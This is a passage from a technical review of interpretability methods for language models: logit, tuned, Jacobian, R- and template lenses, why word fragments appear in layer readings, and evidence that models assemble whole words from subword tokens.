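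Many of the most frequent wrong splits involve spaces, tabs or punctuation, but some break up ordinary words. GPT-2 Small sometimes wrote "normalized" as "_normal" and "ized", and "inspector" as "_inspect" and "or". Each happened about once in every 1,000 to 2,000 generated texts. These two splits separate a stem from its ending, but others don't, such as "_ce" and "iling" for "ceiling" in GPT-2 Medium. Vieira and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which words the models got wrong.

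The effect is larger when a model assigns a probability to unusual text that someone else wrote. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, has spaces before commas and writes hyphens as "@-@". For one passage about an actor, GPT-2 gave the canonical split only 2.7 per cent of the text's total probability, and three other splits ranked higher. Most of the alternatives differed at line breaks, spaces or punctuation, although one split "starring" into "star" and "ring". On the first 4,000 bytes of a WikiText test set, Vieira and colleagues (2024) measured a loss of 0.66 bits per byte for Llama-3.1-8B when counting only the canonical split, and 0.53 when counting other splits too. The sample is small, and because its formatting is odd, the gap is probably smaller for normal prose.

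Leakage is therefore unlikely to explain why first pieces often rank near the top before a word. In the final distribution, a single-token word usually adds almost no probability to its own shorter pieces. When one of those pieces has a high probability, nearly all of it should come from words that the tokenizer does split after that piece.

### What the sum leaves open

The identity constrains the final distribution but does not specify how the layers compute it. In the invented example, two models could both give "pat" a probability of 0.25 through different computations. One might represent "patrolling", "patronising" and "patting" separately in its middle layers and convert all three into "pat" near the end, which would be retokenization with several candidate words. The other might raise the probability of "pat" directly from the context, without representing any of the three words.

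Either way, some part of the network has to do the adding. If a model did have a separate score $z_w$ for each word, on the same scale as its logits, the score of the shared piece would have to be

$$z_{\text{pat}} = \log\left(e^{z_{\text{patrolling}}} + e^{z_{\text{patronising}}} + e^{z_{\text{patting}}}\right)$$

The combined score for "pat" must come from the vector that the layers produce, because the unembedding matrix calculates one dot product per token and the softmax never merges several words into one entry. Late neurons that each convert one word to its first piece could build up this score, and so could neurons that respond to the general topic.

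The identity is also a weaker guide to intermediate layers, because training compares only the final distribution with the text. The probabilities in a logit-lens reading at an earlier layer also add up to one, but the value for "pat" need not match the total for the words that begin with it. The closer a reading is to the final output, the better the sum should explain it. A fragment that appears ten layers before the output and then disappears needs some other explanation.

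Even with retokenization, the model would not have to choose a word before writing its first piece. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it can draw "pat" first and choose among "patrolling", "patronising" and "patting" at the next step. The output alone can't show whether the model had already favoured one of them. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's vector before it writes the first piece, for instance by testing concepts that share a first token.

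## The view that the reading method produces some of the fragments

The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary for any vector, so some token always comes first, even when the vector contains little information about the next word. Vocabularies contain many word pieces, and a noisy reading will put some of them near the top. A fragment that ranks high ten layers before the output and then disappears may never have been a candidate for the next token. The top tokens may also omit information that later layers depend on, according to *PatchLens*.

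### What the logit lens leaves out

From layer $j$ onwards, the model's actual output depends on all the updates still to come:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}\Big(h_i^{(j)} + \sum_{k=j+1}^{m} u_i^{(k)}\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum of the later layers' contributions to zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call this choice somewhat arbitrary. The later layers may add much the same vector on every text, and the final step may depend on it. Without that vector, the unembedding matrix receives input unlike any it gets in normal operation.

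Layers may also use different directions for the same information. The unembedding matrix may not map the direction that represents "patrolling" at layer 15 to "pat". Belrose and colleagues compared how the vectors of Pythia-12B vary at each layer and found that the patterns differed more between layers that were further apart, often with a sharp change at the last layer. They also found a few coordinates that vary far more than the rest and are unevenly distributed across layers. Such a coordinate can raise the logits of the same tokens whatever the text is about.

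To measure the resulting bias, they averaged the probability that the lens gave each token over many texts, and did the same for the model's final output. The two averages should match even if the lens is often wrong about a particular text. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model, they differed by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. The lens's average probability for the tokens GPT-Neo tends to write was typically 16 to 32 times too low, and the missing probability went to other tokens. If those include word pieces, the same pieces will appear in plots of unrelated texts.

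On two other models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often returned the token the model had just read, in more than half of the layers. When the model is partway through a word, that token is a word fragment. In "patrolling", for example, the lens would show "pat" where the model is about to write "rolling", so the fragment would be left over from the input.

### Tokens that score high by resemblance

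A vector that points exactly along one token's row in the unembedding matrix also raises the logit of every token with a similar row. Suppose all rows have the same length and the vector points along the row for "_patrol", which gives that token a logit of 10. A token whose row has a cosine of $c$ with the "_patrol" row then gets a logit of $10c$. The cosine is 1 when the two rows point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

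With a cosine of 0.8, the second token gets a logit of 8 and about a seventh of the probability of "_patrol"; with a cosine of 0.3, it gets a logit of 3 and about a thousandth. Even at 0.3, it ranks above every token with an unrelated row, so a plot of the top few tokens could include it. A probability threshold, such as the 0.1 that Gurgurov and colleagues used, removes the weakest of these cases.

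It is uncertain whether "_pat" and "_patrol" have similar unembedding vectors, because there are few measurements of this similarity among tokens that share spelling. According to *Probability Signature* (2025), tokens get similar unembedding vectors when they tend to follow the same tokens, and spelling has no effect of its own. The vector for "_pat" would then resemble the one for "_patrol" only to the extent that words beginning with the "_pat" token, like "patrolling", appear after the same tokens as "patrol". Its other uses, such as in "patting", would make the two vectors less similar.

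*On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling* (Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest measurement. Near duplicates are tokens that differ only in a capital letter, a leading space or a plural ending, and they make up 35 per cent of Llama-2's vocabulary and 43 per cent of GPT-4's. One experiment gave every token in a vocabulary of 16,000 an artificial twin and used the twin in a random half of cases. The input vectors of each token and its twin started out random and ended up with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and higher for frequent tokens.

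Those twins had the same contexts by design, and real near duplicates seem to be less alike. When Schäfer and colleagues merged real near duplicates into single entries, the model's predictions got worse, which suggests that the model uses the differences between "now" and "Now". The 0.8 figure also applies to input vectors, and the rows of the unembedding matrix could behave differently.

Resemblance between tokens could still explain why a piece without the leading-space marker sometimes ranks high where a new word should start. If "_rolling" scores high, "rolling" may score high too. The two tokens rarely fit the same position, so training should push the model to separate them, and the leading-space neuron in GPT-2 Medium roughly does this. If the separation happens late, these unmarked versions should be common among the top predictions in the middle layers and rare near the output.

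### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, adds a learned correction to each layer's vector before decoding it:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_j(h^{(j)}) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_j h^{(j)} + b_j)$$

The constant $b_j$ stands in for the average of the missing updates, and the matrix $A_j$ converts the directions of layer $j$ into those of the last layer. Training starts from the plain logit lens and adjusts only $A_j$ and $b_j$ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible to the model's final one, on average over ordinary text.

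The correction greatly reduced the bias and gave better predictions of the next token at every layer of the Pythia models. It also worked on models where the logit lens had failed. In one GPT-Neo-2.7B example, the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. Belrose and colleagues then tested whether the tuned lens and the model depend on the same information. They erased directions from the vectors at layer 18 of Pythia-410M and compared the effect on the lens with the effect on the model's output. The two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89.

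The training target is also the method's main weakness, because a lens trained to match the output may show the output too early. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a prompt that asked for the colour of Mars without naming the planet, the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. In the same way, the tuned lens could show "pat" many layers before the model had selected it, so the lens may create some early fragments while it removes others.

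In roughly the first third of the layers, the tuned lens's output barely depended on its input. Its matrix had almost no effect, and its advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_j$. This constant is the same for every text, so at best it can favour tokens that are common overall.

This complicates a result from Gupta and colleagues, who found that with the tuned lens, more than 75 per cent of the top predictions after the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with 33 per cent of the model's final predictions. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers. They attribute the frequent tokens to the model, which they think relies on corpus statistics until it has gathered enough context. As evidence, they report that the most frequent token still dominated after they retrained the lens with a thousandth of the usual updates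 for that token.

The check makes a simple training artefact less likely. But if the constant largely determines the guesses in early layers, as in Sonnet 4.5, the lens itself produces some of them. Either way, the guesses are a poor guide to the output, since about 80 per cent of the very frequent tokens that ranked first after layer 1 no longer ranked first by the end.

A lens that defaults to token frequencies will tend to rank short first pieces shared by many words above rarer whole words, even when the text doesn't make those pieces likely.

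### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built their own lens from cause and effect instead of training it to match the output. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in a final vector changes when a number in an earlier vector changes slightly. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, averages these matrices:

$$J_j = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{t'}^{(m)}}{\partial h_t^{(j)}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}(h^{(j)}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(J_j h^{(j)})\big)$$

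The average runs over a thousand passages of 128 tokens, every position $t$ in them, and every position $t'$ from $t$ onwards. If $J_j$ is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, a token scores high when the vector tends to make the model write it at some point, not necessarily at the next step. The J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token. The researchers accept this because they wanted to find concepts the model is working with, even if it may not be about to write them.

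In Sonnet 4.5, the readings were mostly noise up to about layer 38. From there to about layer 92, they were words for topics and intermediate results, and in the last few layers they switched to the next token. In one test, the model had to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly". At the token "ook", the middle layers gave words such as "fruit" and "orange", and the last layers gave "edly", the rest of the word the model was about to write.

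Other fragments disappear when the logit lens is replaced with the better J-lens. On the Mars prompt, the logit lens gave "vah" and "valea" below layer 58, while the J-lens gave "color" and then "Mars" before "red". Both lenses were applied to the same vectors, so "vah" and "valea" were most likely artifacts of the logit lens.

However, the J-lens produces some fragments itself, because it has one direction per token and so has no entry for a word that spans several. In a scenario where the model discovered material it could use for blackmail, the top readings included "black" and "ext". When an unstated step in a question was "photosynthesis", the closest reading was "phot". This is probably because "mail" becomes likely only once "black" is in the text, so averaging over ordinary passages links the concept mainly to its first token. The readings in these cases are still informative, because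 the fragment stands for the whole concept.

To test this, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) built a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, they had Claude write passages that stop just before $w$ would appear, and averaged the model's vectors at the last position. The direction for $w$ at a given layer is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average for that word, $\mu$ is the average over all passages, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the vectors vary. Multiplying by the inverse reduces the weight of directions that vary a lot in every context, and the small term $\lambda I$ keeps the calculation stable.

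The template lens decoded "blackmail" directly and placed "photosynthesis" near the top. Across 126 questions with an unstated intermediate step of one to four tokens, the J-lens did much worse as the step got longer, while the template lens performed about the same. The template directions also had causal effects. When the researchers swapped the template for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven", the model gave the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* as "German" instead of "Russian". Swapping the J-lens directions for "tch" and "beeth" did not produce this change.

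A template lens can return only words on its list, so a lack of fragments in its readings is not evidence that the model lacks them. Like the tuned lens, it also tends to skip to the answer. In the final layer, its top ten words included the word the model wrote next only 67 per cent of the time. Two other methods, Concept Lens and Patchscopes, search for whole words in different ways.

### A revised lens and a failed replication

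In *R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that the J-lens is least accurate in early layers because errors build up as the derivatives pass back through many layers. Their R-lens treats some quantities, such as the scale factor in each normalization step, as constants in the backward calculation. After the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranked "against" first at layer 4, while the J-lens never showed that word.

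The R-lens also returned far fewer "trash tokens" than the J-lens in early layers. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda use this term for readings that seem meaningless or unrelated to the prompt, including word pieces such as "euw", "tav" and "zinho" and rows of dots and asterisks. The R-lens was no better than the J-lens on the smallest models they tested, but its advantage grew with model size. On 30 questions with an unstated intermediate step, removing the R-lens direction for that step usually lowered accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction did. These results are good evidence that the reading method causes many early fragments. However, they cover early layers, and the trash-token count includes other nonsense as well as word pieces.

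An independent attempt to reproduce the J-lens on GPT-2 had less success. The J-lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. Predicting the next token is the J-lens's acknowledged weak point, but it also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, where its design should have helped. The test used 30 passages to build the lens, and later 150, instead of a thousand. The logit lens also works fairly well on GPT-2 already.

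The replication's finding about frequency is more relevant to fragments. In GPT-2, the final step adds to each token's logit its own fixed amount, which is the same at every reading and correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing these amounts worsened the logit lens's median rank for the correct token at the first layer from 43 to 910. A lens can therefore score well on a rank measure by placing common tokens such as commas and spaces near the top. A high rank for a common first piece is also weak evidence unless the piece ranks higher than it does on unrelated texts.

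### Why late fragments are harder to dismiss

These distortions shrink towards the output and disappear at the last layer, where the reading method skips no updates. In the last few layers of Sonnet 4.5, the logit lens, tuned lens and J-lens converged on the same top token. If "pat" has a high probability in the final distribution, the model is really predicting it, and the explanation must be retokenization or the combined probability of several words. Resemblance between tokens may still affect that probability, but that effect is part of the model's prediction.

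It is less clear how far back from the output this holds. Gurgurov and colleagues counted Latin-letter pieces only in the last ten layers, because earlier readings can be poorly calibrated. They treat the result as a sign of what is decodable, without direct causal evidence. Those ten layers make up almost a third of the 32-layer model. In Sonnet 4.5, the lenses converged only after about layer 92, which would correspond to the last two or three layers of a 32-layer model. The two models may not correspond this closely, but the choice of lens could matter in most of the layers that Gurgurov and colleagues used.

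If late fragments are artefacts of the lens, a better lens applied to the same vectors should replace most of them with whole words that suit the context. Erasing a fragment's direction should barely change what the model writes. The fragments should also vary with the text used to fit the lens, as the top tokens did in He and colleagues' comparison. If the fragments are real, first pieces of words that suit the context should persist under different lenses and grow stronger in layers closer to the output.

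The choice of lens affects how to interpret such a test. The tuned lens is poorly suited to it, because it would show "pat" early whenever the model was going to write that token. The J-lens could still show "pat" even if the model represented "patrolling" as a whole, since it has no entry for the longer word. A useful comparison would therefore run several lenses on the same prompts, count first pieces and continuation pieces separately, and correct for token frequency. The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* has matched J-lenses and R-lenses for eight models and a template lens for one of them, Qwen3.6-27B, so researchers could run much of this comparison without fitting new lenses.

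## Whether models assemble whole words from the pieces they read

Retokenization is possible only if a model represents whole words internally, because otherwise its late layers would have nothing to convert into pieces. Most of the evidence for such representations comes from words the model reads. For these words, researchers know which word the pieces spell and can look for it at the last piece, the first position where the model has seen the whole word. Combining the pieces into a representation of the whole word is called detokenization.

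Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, first tested whether Llama-2-7B can distinguish words from strings that only look like words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling tokens between them, keeping each token in a typical position so that "ing", for example, still came last. At every layer, they classified the vector at the last token using its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Accuracy was close to chance in the first few layers and peaked at 89 per cent at layer 13. The classifier's errors included labelling rare words such as "Unitarianism" as nonwords and plausible inventions such as "nonwith" as words.

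A model might pass this test simply because some tokens often occur together. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated it at the second-to-last token of longer words, where the tokens are just as familiar but the word is incomplete. Accuracy there was only 61 per cent. This makes co-occurrence a less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the model has one more token of context at the last position.

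### Splitting words that have their own token

A harder test is whether the vector identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words from Wikipedia text and split them at random into two to five tokens, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". If the model puts the word back together, its vector at "ts" should come to resemble the vector for the token "cats". They took the vector for "cats" from the input embeddings, which represent tokens as they enter the model. The unembedding matrix would have been less suitable because the model uses it to predict the next token.

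At around layer 15, the original word was the closest match in more than 80 per cent of cases. The rates were only slightly lower when the model did not have the preceding 100 tokens as context, which might have helped it guess some words from the topic. Deleting a letter from "development" makes the tokenizer split it into "de", "vel" and "oment". For words with typos like this, the closest match was the correctly spelled word about 40 per cent of the time. Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B showed similar patterns across their layers.

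Llama-2 would rarely, if ever, have seen "cats" split into "ca" and "ts" during training, so a memorised list of token sequences could not easily produce these results. The model seems to have learned a more general way to combine pieces into words.

### Words that have no token

A word like "patrolling" has no embedding in Llama-2, so there is nothing to compare its vector with. For such words, Kaplan and colleagues used a method from Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*. Patchscopes copies a vector into a different prompt and lets the model express its content in text. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt $S$ and saves the vector at position $i$ after layer $j$. A target prompt $T$ contains a placeholder at position $i^*$. During the run on $T$, the researcher replaces the placeholder's vector at layer $j^*$ with the saved one:

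$$h_{i^*}^{(j^*)}(T) \leftarrow f\left(h_i^{(j)}(S)\right)$$

The function $f$ can leave the vector unchanged or convert it with a learned map. The remaining layers then run as usual, and the model generates its answer. The logit lens is a special case in which the vector goes straight to the last layer.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the method to have the model describe its vector at "Great" in the name "Alexander the Great" at successive layers. The descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander the Great, so the model needed several layers to combine the tokens.

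Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", replacing X with the vector from the last piece of a multi-token word. They counted a success only if the model wrote the whole word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 of Llama-2-7B succeeded in 64 per cent of cases, and vectors from later layers succeeded less often.

| Words | Method | Best rate at a single layer | Recovered at any layer |
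|---|---|---|---|
| Single-token words, split at random | Input embeddings | Over 80%, around layer 15 | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with typos | Input embeddings | About 40%, around layer 15 | 66% |
| Words with no token of their own | Patchscopes | 64%, layers 5–7 | 77.4% |

The last row is not directly comparable with the other two because it uses different words and a different method. Words without a token of their own are usually rarer, and repeating a word in full is a different task from matching one vector with another.

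For 22.6 per cent of the multi-token words, no layer produced a correct repetition. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that these words may be missing from what they call the model's inner lexicon, a store of words larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary. But the test could also fail on words the model does represent, because it gives the model a vector from a middle layer in place of a token embedding, and some vectors may not work there. Llama-3-8B and Yi-6B recovered a larger share of their multi-token words.

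### Two problems with Patchscopes

Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that the layers after the patch can add information that was not in the patched vector. A correct answer therefore shows that the model can get the word from the vector, but the vector may contain only part of the information needed.

Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Faithful-Patchscopes* that this added information can override what the vector contains. In one example, the source prompt described broccoli as purple. They copied the vector for "broccoli" from that prompt into a question asking whether the colour was green or purple, and the model answered "green". Patchscopes gave the colour from the source prompt less often when the model had a strong colour preference for the noun than when it had none, with an average drop of 18.84 per cent across four models.

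These tests were about colours and similar attributes, so they do not directly measure errors in identifying words. A comparable bias could affect the repetition test. It would lower the success rate if a model wrote a common word in place of a similar rare one, and raise it if the model completed a familiar word from a vector that identifies only some of its pieces.

A model could also pass the repetition test without representing a word. The vector at the last piece might contain a list of the pieces in order, which the model could copy out. To test for this, researchers have to check whether the pieces are still identifiable in the vector.

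### Token erasure

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which here takes the model's vector at one position and predicts a token at or near that position. They trained separate probes for each layer to identify the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next one.

They then tested the probes on factual prompts that the model completed correctly. At most positions, the probes could still identify the current token and recent ones after many layers. But at the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for the current and earlier tokens fell sharply in the early layers, which did not happen at "Star". Accuracy fell in the same way at the last token of multi-token words in Wikipedia articles. Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure and interpret it as a sign that the model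 replaces the tokens with a representation of the word or name.

They also turned the effect into a score for any sequence of tokens. For position $t$ and offset $i$, let $P_i^{(j)}$ be the probability that the probe at layer $j$ gives to the correct token at $t+i$. The drop between layer 1 and layer 9 is

$$\delta(t,i) = P_i^{(1)}(t+i) - P_i^{(9)}(t+i)$$

For a sequence of $n$ tokens from position $p$ to position $q$, the erasure score is

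$$\psi_{p,q} = \frac{D_{\text{in}} - D_{\text{out}} + \delta(q,0)}{2n+1}$$

The two sums cover the drops for the tokens one and two places before each position in the sequence. $D_{\text{in}}$ adds up the drops for tokens in the sequence, and $D_{\text{out}}$ adds up the drops for tokens before the sequence. A sequence scores high when its positions lose information about earlier tokens in the sequence but not about the text before it. The term $\delta(q,0)$ raises the score when the last position also loses information about its own token.

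In an example with invented numbers, the word is "patrolling". At the token "rolling", the probability for "rolling" drops by 0.7 and the probability for "pat" drops by 0.6. The drops for tokens before the word add up to 0.3, so the score is (0.7 + 0.6 − 0.3)/5, or 0.2. Subtracting the drops for earlier tokens also lowers the score of a sequence that starts partway through a word. For example, Llama-2 splits "Calgary" into "Cal", "g" and "ary", and the sequence "g" and "ary" scores lower if the probability for "Cal" drops at those positions.

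The score works poorly for listing a model's vocabulary. Feucht and colleagues used it to divide 500 Wikipedia articles into sequences and kept those that appeared more than once. For Llama-2-7B, 44.9 per cent of these sequences were multi-token words or named entities, but they included fewer than 2 per cent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama-3-8B, only 5 per cent were words or entities. Many of the others were longer phrases, such as "gold medalists", perhaps because that model has a token vocabulary four times as large and splits fewer words. No independent list exists of the words a model represents, so it's hard to tell a mistake in the score from an unexpected vocabulary item.

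The drop in probe accuracy is more informative than the list. In Llama-2-7B, accuracy drops in roughly the same early layers that gave Kaplan and colleagues their best repetitions. If the vector were only a list of pieces, repetition should get worse as the pieces become harder to identify. The comparison is indirect because the two studies used different words, and a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complex form. Some information about spelling must remain available, since the model could still write out the word.

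### From attention to the MLP

Probes and Patchscopes can locate a word representation but reveal little about how the model builds it. Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to find which parts of the model build it. They took English words that have their own token, split them artificially, and compared the model's vector at the last piece with its vector for the unsplit word. Their measure, canonicity, is the cosine similarity between the two vectors shortly before the last layer (layer 30 in Llama-2-7B).

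The model behaves more normally on splits with high canonicity. Its top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the unsplit word in 78 per cent of cases among the fifth of splits with the highest scores, and in 24 per cent among the lowest fifth.

They then paired successful splits with unsuccessful ones that shared either their last piece or their first, with more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. Llama-2-7B reassembled "poor" well from "po" and "or" but did badly with "error" from "err" and "or". Because the last piece is the same in both, any difference at that position must come from the earlier piece. In a pair with the same first piece, the model did well with "folder" from "fo" and "lder" but badly with "food" from "fo" and "od".

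For pairs like "poor" and "error", Busigin and Pinter copied the attention output at the last piece from the successful run into the unsuccessful one. Doing this at the second layer, which they call layer 1 because they number from zero, closed 53 per cent of the gap between the two runs, more than copying any other single component at any layer. The model's vector moved towards "poor", although its input spelled "error". Three attention heads accounted for most of the effect.

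The same patch closed 50.8 per cent of the gap for split words but 6.2 per cent, on the same measure, for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The effect on split words was therefore not just a general effect of changing the previous token.

For pairs like "folder" and "food", copying the attention output at layer 1 closed only 1 per cent of the gap, because attention brings almost the same information from "fo" in both runs. Copying that layer's MLP output closed 53 per cent. Attention therefore brings information about the earlier piece to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the piece already there. The three heads' output pointed only slightly towards the embedding of the whole word, so the MLP seems to do much of the assembly.

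Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble. For words split into two tokens, the vector at the last token held enough information to close 80 per cent of the gap after layer 2, but for words split into six, this took until layer 6. The tokens in between help by passing on information about the first token.

### How depth varies between models

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they tested, but the number of layers involved varied. Words split into two tokens took one to five layers in models with rotary position embeddings, which build the distance between tokens into attention. They took five to ten layers in models that learn a separate vector for each position. BLOOM, which uses another scheme based on relative distance, needed five layers for words split into two tokens and 17 for words split into four. Size, depth and training data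 did not distinguish the models that needed few layers from those that needed many. Busigin and Pinter think that attention can find the previous piece more easily when it has direct access to relative distance, but they have not tested this.

They also used the early layers to predict whether the model would assemble a word. Their predictor is a single direction, the difference between the average vector for successful splits and the average for unsuccessful ones. They measured its accuracy as the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, which is 0.5 for guessing. In Llama-2-7B, it was 0.94 for words on their own and 0.97 for words in sentences. Across all twelve models, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 for words on their own and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences. These figures probably overstate how well it would work on typical splits, because the test used only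 splits in the top and bottom fifths for canonicity.

A larger limitation is that the study includes only words that have their own token, because measuring canonicity requires comparison with an unsplit version. This excludes words like "patrolling", which the tokenizer always splits. For those words, the repetition and erasure results are better evidence, although they give less detail about the mechanism.

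Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, found signs of the first step in GPT-2's weights, without running the model on any text. They separated the attention scores in the first layer into parts that depend on the tokens and parts that depend on their positions. The part that compares two tokens is

$$\frac{e_i\, W_h\, e_k^{\top}}{\sigma_i\, \sigma_k}$$

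where $e_i$ and $e_k$ are the embeddings of the current and an earlier token, $W_h$ combines the weights that head $h$ uses to compare them, and the $\sigma$ terms come from normalization. For the current token "iens", one head gave its highest score in the whole vocabulary to "sap", as in "sapiens". "Al", as in "Aliens", came second. Across the vocabulary, this head tended to give higher scores to pairs that occur often in text. Other parts of the score favoured nearby tokens.

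Both tendencies would help bring pieces of a word together, but the head also favours pairs such as "Michael Jackson". Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that they have explained only part of the process, because a model should merge nearby tokens only when they belong together. Busigin and Pinter's results also suggest that the first layer only begins the merging in GPT-2 models. In two larger versions of GPT-2, the first two layers closed just 2.3 per cent of the gap. Kaplan and colleagues cite Ferrando and Voita, who observed attention heads that promote merging word pieces.

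### Looking a word up or building it

The word "lexicon" suggests a store of entries from which the model retrieves the one that matches the pieces. Kaplan and colleagues propose a looser version, in which several vectors combine to represent a word and the model may store the same word in more than one layer. They think this store is in the MLPs. In their experiment with typos, MLP outputs began to match the intended word a few layers before the residual stream did.

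They also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing", then removed the MLP outputs at "ing" that matched the whole word. This affected about 5 per cent of layers and reduced the recovery rate from 85 to 18 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had almost no effect. In another test, they split a country's name in two and asked the model for the country's capital. Accuracy fell from 88 to 41 per cent when they removed the matching outputs and to 74 per cent when they removed random ones. The model therefore needs the word representation to answer questions about the country, although part of the drop comes from the general damage of removing outputs.

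Busigin and Pinter disagree with the idea that the model retrieves separate entries. They multiplied the layer-1 MLP's output by factors from 0 to 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at normal strength, then declined. They argue that a lookup would have produced a sudden step. This conclusion seems too strong, because if the MLP retrieved a stored vector and added it to the residual stream, scaling that vector would also shift the result gradually. To distinguish the two accounts, researchers would need to vary the MLP's input and see whether its output switches abruptly from one word to another.

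Whether later layers use the representation as a word matters more for retokenization than how the model arrives at it. The test with capitals is good evidence that later layers do use it this way, at least for country names.

### Reading one character at a time

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) went further and split whole questions into single characters. They decoded the vectors with the model's output matrix and measured what share of the original tokens appeared among the top five entries at any position. At the best layer, this share ranged from 57.7 to 96.8 per cent across three models and four sets of questions.

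This count may be too high, since a token can appear in the list because the model predicted it before reading it or because it resembles something elsewhere in the question. Yang and colleagues report that their main conclusions held when they looked for each token only among its own characters.

They also removed each original token's direction from the vectors at its characters, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy on the questions dropped substantially when the removal started in early layers and hardly at all when it started in late ones. Blocking attention between the characters of the same token also did more damage in early layers. These findings support the view that models assemble the pieces early and use the result. However, starting the removal earlier also changes more layers, which may explain some of the difference in accuracy.

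A token can be readable in a model's vectors without the model making good use of it, so the recovery rate alone does not explain how well a model handles input split into single characters. On the easier of two sets of science questions, Qwen2.5-7B recovered 75.0 per cent of tokens and lost 2.3 percentage points of accuracy compared with normal input, while Llama-3.2-3B recovered 72.2 per cent and lost 35.8 points.

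### The word just read and the word to come

Given these results, a stem that appears in a logit-lens plot at the last piece of a word is poor evidence that the model is about to write that stem. For example, if the text is "The patrolling guards", the lens might show "patrol" at the position of "rolling". Here "patrol" is probably the closest available token to the word the model has just read, rather than a prediction of the next word, which would be "guards" or something like it.

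Kaplan and colleagues avoided this confusion by using input embeddings to look for the current word. Most logit-lens plots use the unembedding matrix, which should favour the next token, but Yang and colleagues found input words with that matrix too. In Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, most of these words became readable only in the middle to late layers, where removing them had little effect on the answers. Some late entries in a plot may therefore be input words that no longer have much effect on the answer.

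In Llama-2-7B, the vector's match with the current word weakens after about layer 15, possibly because the vector shifts towards the next token. By this measure, traces of the current word are less likely near the output. One check is to keep the current word fixed and change the text before it so that a different word should follow. Predictions should change with the expected next word, while traces of the current word should mostly stay the same.

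A model that fails to assemble a word from its pieces can also produce fragments in its real predictions. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", Llama-2-7B continued with sensible tokens such as "technology". When they split it into "advance" and "d", the model predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treated "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet". The model itself, not the lens, produced these continuation pieces where a new word should start. Such errors could explain a few of the puzzling fragments in ordinary text, but the tokenizer would not normally split "advanced" this way, and nobody in these studies measured how often the tokenizer's own splits cause the same mistake.

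### Why reading words does not settle how models write them

When a model reads "patrolling", it only has to combine two pieces that are already in its input (detokenization), but before it writes the word, it has neither piece. It could represent whole words when reading and still predict the next token directly from the context, without representing the word to come. The late neurons that seem to write words out are evidence for a reverse step, in which the model turns a whole word back into tokens, but detokenization does not require that step.

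The repetition test shows that a model can turn a single vector into the right series of tokens. For "unhappiness", it received one vector and wrote "un", "h" and "appiness". However, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the vector at the input, so any layer could have contributed to the conversion. The model was also copying a word it already had, whereas in ordinary writing it would first have to choose one.

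In another experiment, which connects reading and writing more closely, they added multi-token words to Llama-2-7B's vocabulary as single tokens. For each word, they took the vector from the earliest layer at which Patchscopes could decode the word. They converted this vector into a new input embedding and a new row of the unembedding matrix, using linear maps learned from words that already had their own tokens. They then trained two small correction matrices on 20 million tokens of text and left the rest of the model unchanged.

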